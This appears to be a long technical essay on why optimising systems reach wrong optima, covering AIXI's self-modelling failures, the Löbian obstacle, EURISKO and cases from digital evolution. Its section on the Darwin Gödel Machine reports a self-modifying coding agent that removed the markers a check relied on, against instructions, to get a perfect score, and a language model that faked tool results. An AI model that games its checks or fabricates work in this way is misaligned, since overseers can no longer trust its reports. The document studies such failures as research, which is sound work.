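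Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents by the true measure in every task. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball.

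Pinball was the only one of the three tasks in which Taylor's guarantee applied, since trapping the ball could only make the true result worse than the score. Carey suggests that the quantilizers might do worse in practice than in theory because they were based on only a sample of human play and the networks copied it imperfectly. A small $q$ makes the first problem worse. The top 1% of 3,835 recordings is about 38 games, whereas the top 1% of 380 is about four.

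## Correct objectives and mistaken self-models

Most plans include predictions about the planner. If the greenhouse computer decides to water moderately today and inspect the leaves tomorrow, it assumes that tomorrow it will still be running and will still choose to inspect them. An agent with the right utility function, an accurate evaluator and accurate sensors can therefore do badly because it is wrong about itself, which is a pursuit failure. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that a complete self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, so the agent can't avoid such errors by storing one.

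### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI makes its choices from outside every world it considers, so its hypotheses can describe an anvil falling on a computer, but not the anvil stopping AIXI from choosing. Its formula has another maximisation at the next step whatever the anvil hits. Suppose an approximation of AIXI runs on a computer and controls an arm that can pull an anvil down onto it. If the agent expects a small reward for pulling, it may drop the anvil on its own hardware. Researchers call this the *anvil problem*.

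AIXI considers programs in which every reward after the anvil falls is zero, and it would leave the anvil alone if it assigned one of them a high enough probability. But it can't learn from its own experience that such a program is correct. Every action it has taken so far has brought another percept, and dropping the anvil on itself would leave nothing running to learn from the result.

Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a related test, the Heating Up game. An agent can take one prize from a box or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. If a thermometer detects that the agent's hardware is too hot, the prizes are destroyed. Soares argued that AIXI could not handle this because it doesn't know that hardware computes its choices. Wyeth (2025) disagrees in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, arguing that if an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations it runs, it can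 learn that the prizes are ruined after long ones, just as it learns any other regularity.

Wyeth thinks AIXI has more trouble when damage changes its actions. His example, which Samuel Alexander suggested, is a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose the robot gains 10 reward for cleaning a room, but a flipped bit makes it spill waste and lose 50. After a spill, AIXI's history shows that it spilled the waste and lost reward. It then plans to enter the room again and not spill anything. It never learns that the room causes spills, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them.

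Wyeth and Hutter's *hardened AIXI* deals with this by recalculating at every step which actions it would have chosen in the past. Its history then shows that it chose to clean and that waste spilled anyway, so it can attribute the spill to the room.

Designers might instead try to patch the utility function. A penalty of a million for the end of AIXI's choices would change nothing, because AIXI considers no future in which they end. A penalty for an event AIXI can predict, such as an anvil hitting a particular computer, would work. But the designers would have to list every such hazard, and they would also have to get the size of each penalty right. If a room flips the fatal bit with probability $p$, entering it is really worth

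$$10(1-p)-50p=10-60p,$$

while AIXI expects 10. The correct penalty is therefore $60p$, which depends on the very fact about the room that the robot can't learn. With one fixed penalty for all radioactive rooms, the robot would enter some that it should avoid or avoid some that it should clean. The original objective had no such defect.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proving it, that this version of AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed it and called it *joint AIXI*. Each of its hypotheses generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, so the agent's actions count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. If hypothesis $\nu_i$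 starts with weight $w_i$, its weight after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is

$$\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}.$$

Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and one assigns the next action a probability of 0.9 while the other assigns it 0.1. After joint AIXI takes the action, the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.9. Ordinary AIXI would keep both weights at 0.5 until the next percept arrived.

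The agent's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so the true source of its actions is not among the hypotheses. The usual learning guarantees therefore don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter deal with this by assuming the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter then consider an extremely simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. A person would notice the copying almost immediately, but they use an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably predicts it. The probability it gives to the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1.

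Ordinary AIXI can't fail this way. Suppose the program "copy the action" starts with a weight of 1/1000. It predicts every reward correctly, so the probability AIXI gives to the whole series of rewards never falls below 1/1000. Each correct reward to which AIXI gives a probability of only 0.9 multiplies that total by 0.9, so this can happen at most 65 times. Joint AIXI has no such lower bound, because the copying program doesn't specify the actions. A hypothesis that covers both actions and rewards must also account for the adversary's choices, and no computer program could generate the sequence that makes joint AIXI fail.

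Part of the trouble is that the universal distribution, the weighted mixture of all these hypotheses, assigns some probability to the sequence ending. *Normalisation* removes this probability by rescaling those of the possible next symbols to add up to 1. If the mixture assigns 0.72 to a 1, 0.08 to a 0 and 0.2 to the sequence ending, the normalised probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the agent eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic computable environment, including the copying environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

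Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is still open. They also have no guarantee that learning is fast. It is also unclear whether the negative result matters in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequence that makes it fail. They don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

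Better predictions of percepts would not keep the robot out of the radioactive room. Joint AIXI learns from its past actions, but it plans as though it will control all its future actions.

### Agents that predict their own choices

*Reflective oracles* remove the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program consults the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half, which makes the program output 1 half the time.

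In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor used such an oracle to build *reflective AIXI*. Both the agent and its hypotheses can consult the oracle, so the worlds it considers can contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle more and more closely. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. Such an agent has no obvious use for a faster processor, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

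Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. It chooses only its next action and predicts what it will do afterwards. A robot built this way could learn that it tends to spill waste in a certain room and then avoid that room. But Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers, and gave no example where this is true. Reflective oracles make it possible to construct one.

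An agent that predicts its own choices can also trust itself too little. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent that wants to move to another island and is an excellent swimmer. It knows that once it is in the water it could swim or let itself sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −10. If the agent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it will choose to swim, jumping is worth

$$0.8\times1-0.2\times10=-1.2,$$

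so it stays on the shore. It would in fact have swum, but it never finds out because it never jumps. An agent that planned the whole trip in advance would go, but that agent couldn't learn that radiation changes its actions. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable. Catt and colleagues' convergence proof rules out cases like the swimmer's with a technical condition that, in his view, essentially assumes the conclusion.

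Wyeth tried to do better with an agent that combines one-step planning, a reflective oracle and joint predictions of actions and percepts. He gave a proof that the agent does nearly as well as possible if it is almost certain that it will keep choosing the same way. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take.

The swimmer's objective is correct too, since drowning is much worse than staying put. A bonus of 2 for jumping would lead the swimmer to jump, but the same bonus would also lead an agent to jump if it really does sink one time in five.

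*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Each agent considers whole *universes*, each containing the agent and its surroundings. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among those it considers. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this condition while still including every computable universe.

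The paper is mainly about cooperation. If two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate, each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, and both can end up cooperating. The paper proves that such agents come to play approximately the best response to their own beliefs, including beliefs about themselves. That standard seems to allow the swimmer to stay on the shore forever, because staying is the best response to its mistaken belief.

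### Why an agent can't trust an identical successor

An agent that builds a more capable successor can't work out all the successor's decisions in advance, so it needs a more general reason to trust the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. An agent that acts on proofs might naturally trust its successor on the grounds that the successor acts only on what it proves, and that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem (1955) prevents the agent from relying on the second claim when both agents use the same axioms.

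Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ itself. T can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove that statement. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose T proves that if T proves φ, then φ is true.
2. Gödel's methods allow us to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ is true".
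3. If T proves ψ, it also proves that it has proved ψ, and from these two facts it can prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
4. Together with the supposition, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves ψ, then φ is true". This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T can then prove that it has proved ψ, and φ follows.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, claiming that φ is true if T proves it amounts to claiming that T is consistent. If T proved this claim, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

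*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how this blocks a harmless rewrite. In the paper's design, an untrusted component suggests an action and a proof that the action is worth at least as much as a fixed fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof is invalid. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that the agent never does worse than its fallback.

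Suppose the greenhouse computer works this way, with moderate watering as its fallback, and considers installing a faster copy of itself. The copy will either water moderately or follow a schedule that it has proved to be at least as good. To approve the copy, the computer must show that any schedule the copy proves to be at least as good really is. It could check a particular proof, but the copy hasn't written any yet. If the computer's axioms guaranteed in advance that the conclusions of all such proofs were true, then by Löb's theorem they would also prove that every possible schedule is at least as good as moderate watering, including one that floods the greenhouse. Sound axioms therefore provide no such guarantee, so the computer can't approve the copy, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

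*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent about to rewrite itself can't affirm that even its current reasoning is sound.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine meets the same obstacle when it considers switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms. It also has trouble evaluating the option of staying as it is, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they weren't, it might later accept a false proof that happened to recommend the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that a proposed rewrite is strictly better than staying the same. Schmidhuber's theorem remains true, because it guarantees that any rewrite the machine accepts is good by its axioms, not that the machine can accept one.

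A simple way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. T₀ is the standard axioms of set theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds the claim that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then trust a successor using T₆. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

Changing the utility function doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the fallback is worth 0.6, and the designers add a bonus for self-modification. If the agent can prove nothing useful about its successor, it can guarantee only that the successor's work is worth at least 0. A bonus of 0.6 would allow the agent to approve the faster copy, but also a successor that did nothing. With a smaller bonus, the agent would still have to prove that the successor does some useful work.

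### The button that nobody presses

Suppose instead that designers give the agent an axiom stating that whatever its successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent's goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave everything unchanged for the next step. It reasons that if it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent concludes that it can wait. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

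The objective is again correct. It assigns 1 to futures in which the agent presses the button and 0 to the future in which it never does. Replacing that 0 with −1,000,000 would have no effect, because the agent thinks it has proved that this future won't happen.

An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that its successor will press the button, so it presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way these axioms avoid the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

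Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true, which would allow an unlimited line of successors. The theories are consistent, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they prove some false statements. Yudkowsky reports a theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox* that every such sequence has only *nonstandard models*. A nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers. In such a model, "the agent presses the button at step $n$, for some $n$" can be true because $n$ is one of the extra numbers, even though no clock would ever reach that step.

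Fallenstein's alternative is a sequence of theories that prove only true statements, each proving the next one consistent. Fallenstein and Soares explain that such theories can support trust in a restricted kind of claim, which says that a condition holds at every time $t$ and that a computer can check for each $t$. An example of such a condition is "up to time $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world". An agent can then justify an endless series of rewrites. "Somebody will eventually press the button" isn't a claim of this kind, because no finite period without a press can refute it.

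To use this method for utilities, Fallenstein and Soares discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, all the steps after the first hundred together add less than 0.0003 to the total. The agent can therefore compare finite stretches of two endless futures, with a small allowance for the rest.

This is the best case for patching the utility function. If pressing the button one step later is worth only 0.9, waiting can't be as good as pressing now, and an agent with consistent axioms will press it. But discounting wouldn't help an agent that had the axiom about its successor's proofs and used the same axioms as its successor. By Löb's theorem its axioms would be inconsistent, so it could prove that waiting is better whatever its utility function was. The discount also leads to the wrong choice if the designers don't mind when the agent presses the button.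 Suppose pressing now works half the time, while ten steps of preparation would make it certain to work. The designers would want the agent to prepare, but with the discount, waiting is worth only $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the agent presses immediately.

Critics also doubt that the paradox matters for real machines, because it requires an endless future. If the agents knew which step was the last, the agent at that step would have to press the button. This is a fair objection to using the paradox to predict how real machines will behave, but a weaker one to using it to test reasoning, since a system that proves a false statement about the button may prove other false statements.

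### Do real agents need proofs?

Hibbard objects that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistics, because the proofs depend on assumed probabilities about what the agent will observe and whether its memory works. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend using it to reason about a successor's program, where an agent might want very high confidence.

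Similar problems can arise without formal proofs about programs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two replacements that avoid this. Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve these problems. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

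Stuart Armstrong nevertheless observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. In the simplest proof, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Self-modification then gains nothing, because for any policy that includes it, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later reasoning.

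A more realistic agent makes each choice separately and has to guess what it will do on other occasions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that each time it chooses, it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red. Red then has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it chooses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. Its prediction that it would probably choose red is correct, so its experience gives it no reason to change.

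Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, the agent rates each of that policy's choices at least as highly as its own. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent's trust in itself then comes from the assumption rather than from its knowledge of how it makes decisions.

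## Recorded cases in evolved and self-rewriting programs

Working programs that rewrite themselves do not use proofs. They try a change, score the result and keep what scores well, as do programs that evolve through random changes. Researchers have described several cases in which such a program scored very high but its designers rejected the result. The descriptions are often detailed enough for a reader to ask whether the specification S or the machinery was at fault.

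### EURISKO's most valuable heuristic

In *EURISKO* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a program that searched for new ideas in fields such as number theory, chip design and a naval war game, and for new *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that guided its search. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could examine and rewrite one another. Each had a Worth, a number up to 1,000 rating how useful it had been, and other things being equal, EURISKO gave priority to heuristics with a higher Worth.

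One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, called H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see what made it so good. After monitoring it, he found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was an evaluator fault. Worth was supposed to measure usefulness, but the program calculated it from records that any heuristic could change, so H gave 999 to a rule that had mainly taken credit. It was also wireheading by input tampering, since H59 falsified only the records. Lenat explains what Worth should reflect, including how little computing time a concept has wasted and how many changes to it were fruitful, so Worth had a definition apart from the code that computed it. Without that definition, the objective itself could be called flawed.

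Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added to it. He eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. This restricted what could interfere with Worth without changing what Worth meant.

Another heuristic directed EURISKO to eliminate all machine-written heuristics, on the premise that they were terrible. This heuristic was one of the first EURISKO eliminated, which solved the problem. Lenat reports no wrong score here. The program began acting on a false premise about its own parts, so this was a pursuit failure that ended harmlessly by luck.

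EURISKO also depended on a person to notice its mistakes. Lenat reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of running, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that the program's practical success relied heavily on this outside judgement.

EURISKO exploited the war game's rules too, but Lenat had no objection. Players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget, and a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit did no harm. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, and the organisers, who objected to the loopholes, changed the rules. Lenat admits that such loopholes have little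 to do with real naval design, but he wanted to win the tournament. S and D therefore agreed, and the fleet was not a wrong optimum.

### A landing force that overflowed to zero

In digital evolution, a program makes altered copies of candidate solutions, scores them with a *fitness function*, and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results from researchers who use this method.

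In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier. A landing plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A simulator calculated the forces, and the fitness function rewarded low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

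He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The successful controllers produced a force too large for the simulator's number format, and the value rolled over to zero. (An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0.) Zero force means no stress, so a controller that would have wrecked the plane got a perfect score.

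The implementation was flawed, because the specification would have given such a landing a terrible score. The kind of flaw depends on whether the simulator counts as part of the evaluator. If it does, the evaluator was at fault, because it returned the wrong score for the controller. If the simulator counts as a model of the world and only the stress formula is the evaluator, the formula correctly scored an imaginary gentle landing. The error was then in the prediction, as with the greenhouse computer that predicted 45 saleable kilos.

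As in the argument about plans that trigger hardware faults, the search kept the candidates that broke the calculation because they scored well. The trigger wasn't rare, though. An overflow can happen whenever the force is large enough, so the search was likely to find one quickly. The computer also handled the overflow as designed, so the mistake was in the simulator's code.

The experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, since a search that exploits bugs is also good at finding them.

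### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which the evaluator tested physical circuits instead of simulated ones. Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times per second. Engineers normally use a capacitor for the timing, but he allowed only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches and measured what each circuit did.

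Layzell had first rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation. This failed because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate at all. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. For frequencies $f$ above 60 cycles per second, the fitness was

$$a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\big),$$

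where $a$ is the average strength of the output and $k$ is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal, and the final bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target. At lower frequencies the fitness was just $a$. Each test took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, which is enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

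Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. These circuits had apparently become radio receivers. Computers in the laboratory gave off radio waves, and the circuits amplified signals that stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds that counted toward the score. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

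Here the objective was flawed. The transistors worked, and Bird and Layzell report no error in the measuring equipment. The formula rewarded amplification and a briefly steady frequency, and the receivers provided both. It didn't require the circuit to generate the signal itself, just as nobody had told o3 that its kernel must do the computation itself. Layzell deliberately included the reward for noise in the formula, which supports this reading, although one could instead take S to be "oscillate steadily" and treat the 2-millisecond test as a poor implementation of it.

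Other circuits did oscillate, but only under the conditions in which they had evolved. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through it to earth. Another set of oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The scores were accurate for that laboratory, but the formula did not reward circuits for working elsewhere.

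These circuits show what a dualistic model leaves out. Layzell simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects he expected, and the simulated versions didn't oscillate. A simulated circuit also can't pick up radio waves unless someone has included them in the simulation. For this reason, Bird and Layzell value the radio as a discovery, although it was a wrong optimum for people who needed an oscillator. They know of only one earlier device that had built a new kind of sensor for itself.

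### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's original design with a test. The system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays fixed. The agents can rewrite the program around it, including the program's tools, instructions and the order of its steps.

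The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most successful agents attempt 200.
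5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. The agents had learned to replace single passages of a file instead of the whole file, and to attempt a problem several times and choose the best result.

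Most of this gain was probably real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the problems in Polyglot, a second benchmark that had played no part in its selection, while the first agent solved 14.2%. The improvement also carried over to other language models. An agent that had only exploited loopholes in the SWE-bench tests would probably not do so well elsewhere.

Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't compare a rewrite with continuing to search, and it often keeps agents that are worse than their parents. Keeping them turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. But a test score measures only how well an agent does on the test, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that success at coding tasks reflects the ability to make further improvements.

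The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Another experiment showed that they could still affect their scores in other ways.

### The missing markers

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long conversation, it sometimes made up its use of tools. In one case it wrote a command to run six tests and a result in which they all passed, although it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used their system to look for agents that didn't do this.

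To detect made-up tool use, the researchers had the agent's program insert marker tokens into its records whenever it really used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers. If it found any, the model had imitated a record of tool use without using the tool.

Each agent attempted three coding tasks. On each task it could earn up to 1 point for having no detected inventions. If there were none, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools every time the program called the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, out of 2.

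Agent 96 was one of two agents that stood out over 150 rounds. It scored 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues judged its progress genuine. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and later versions tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. Deleting invented results doesn't stop the language model from producing them, but it can keep the rest of the program from relying on them.

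Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two rewrites without solving the problem. It removed the code that put markers in the records, then stored the same information in a different format. Without the markers, the check no longer detected what the model had made up. The agents had been instructed not to change the markers.

Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking*, meaning that a system improves the measured score without solving the underlying problem. They hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and they report that objective hacking was more frequent when they left the functions visible. Hiding the functions still didn't stop agent 114, which could defeat the check by editing its own program.

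It is unclear whether the agent was trying to cheat, but the system would have ranked it first either way. A comment in the agent's new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like ordinary tidying.

Agent 114 is hard to classify. If S was "don't invent tool use", the evaluator was at fault, because it gave a perfect score to an agent that still invented tool use. If S was the scoring rule itself, the objective was flawed, because it rewarded the absence of markers. The name "objective hacking" fits the second reading. The instruction supports the first, because it shows the designers knew the score was valid only while the markers stayed in place.

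The instructions to the agents explicitly forbade changing the markers. If those instructions count as part of the marker check's specification, the check miscomputed according to Buda and colleagues' test for pragmatic miscomputation.

### Certificates for a chosen score

Another problem with replacing proofs by tests is that a useless change can pass by luck, especially if the system tests many of them. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control this risk. Their system accepts a change only when fresh test results provide strong statistical evidence that it raises a utility the designers have declared in advance:

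$$U(s)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[r(s,Z)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a version of the system, $Z$ is a randomly chosen test case and $r$ is the score on that case, between 0 and 1.

Suppose attempt $k$ has a probability of at most $\alpha_k$ of accepting a change that doesn't raise $U$. The probability of ever accepting one is then at most the sum of all the $\alpha_k$. The designers can keep this sum below a limit $\delta$, however long the system runs, by making the tests steadily stricter, for example with

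$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test may be wrong 2.5% of the time, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a system adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems. In 76.5% of its 40-round runs at one setting, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

Strict tests need a lot of evidence. According to Wu and colleagues' formula for the simplest test they analyse, about 230 fresh test cases are enough for an 80% chance of approving a gain of 30 percentage points on the first attempt. For a gain of 2 points, the number rises to about 51,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks per agent, so this test could not have certified many of its smaller steps.

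More evidence would not have exposed agent 114. If the declared utility is the marker score, the agent did improve it, and a larger sample would only make the certificate more certain. Wu and colleagues state clearly that the guarantee covers only the declared evaluation.

They also require a protected layer, containing the evaluator and certificate code, that changes to the system can't rewrite or bypass. This layer serves the same purpose as EURISKO's meta-level. But agent 114 left the checking function intact and changed its own code, which supplied the markers. To stop it, the designers would have had to protect the record-keeping as well. If the declared utility were "no invented tool use", the agent would have bypassed the evaluator, and the theorem would no longer apply because it assumes the evaluator can't be bypassed.

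Researchers have continued to work on both problems in 2026. Wu and colleagues discuss SEA, a system released in July that builds on their method. SEA comes without a proof that its statistical checks stay safe in combination, when accepted changes alter the conditions for later ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) studies coding agents that rewrite the program around their language model. The researchers choose the best agent by its score on one set of problems and report its score on another. In one experiment with GPT-4o, they used 48 problems to guide the search. The chosen agent solved an average of 87.0% of 100 other problems, compared with 81.2% for the original agent.

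Using fresh problems removes the optimizer's curse, because the chosen agent's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. It gives less protection against objective hacking. The same kind of automatic checker marks both sets, so an edit that exploited a flaw in the checker could score well on both.

### Where the two kinds of flaw meet

Lehman and colleagues sort many of their cases into two groups that resemble flawed objectives and flawed implementations. In the first, the fitness function rewards something other than what the experimenter intended. In the second, evolution exploits a bug in software or hardware.

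Some of their cases fit this division easily. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests worked as written, so the flaw was in the objective.

A team evolving soft robots had the opposite problem, a flawed implementation. To save time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have very few cells, sank into the ground between steps, and moved using the force with which the simulator pushed them out. Each robot's body therefore determined how accurate its evaluation was.

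Other cases are harder to classify. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms supplied a formula for the forces between atoms, and evolution put all the atoms at the same point. Lehman and colleagues count this as a badly specified fitness function. But the physicists wanted to minimize the true energy, and their formula gave the wrong value for an extreme arrangement, much as Feldt's simulator did for an extreme force.

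In another experiment with GenProg, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files stored on the computer. One program deleted the files. The scoring code treated a missing target as a perfect match, so the program and all its competitors got perfect scores. The program had tampered with the evaluator's data, the scoring code had a bug, and nobody had specified what score a program should get when there was nothing to match.

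The carbon atoms, the deleted files and agent 114 are hard to classify because each score was a good measure only under a condition that the designers took for granted and left out of the scoring rule. The atoms had to stay apart, the target files had to exist, and the program had to keep its markers. If the condition belongs to the specification, the implementation failed to enforce it; otherwise, the specification was incomplete.

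Lehman and colleagues think that badly chosen fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprises in digital evolution. This is an impression from experienced researchers, not a count, and they chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being interesting. A wrong optimum that nobody noticed could not appear in the collection. In the cases described here, the machine faults were all errors in simulators or scoring code, or records that a program under evaluation could change, and no case came from a chip that computed incorrectly.

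## Telling a flawed objective from a flawed implementation

Robert Feldt could attribute the fault to the aircraft-carrier simulator because he could inspect it and find the force that had overflowed to zero. If he had seen only the controllers that were selected, the results could also have been explained by an evaluator that correctly implemented an objective that rewarded wrecked planes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. The machine has to infer both a person's *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and their *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all their biases and mistakes.

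### Agents that act alike

Suppose the greenhouse computer waters moderately on cool days and heavily on hot days, but the designers want moderate watering every day. The table gives four explanations. Each pair of numbers shows the rewards for moderate and heavy watering, in that order.

| Explanation | Cool day | Hot day | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward |
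| Anti-rational agent with reversed goals | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward |
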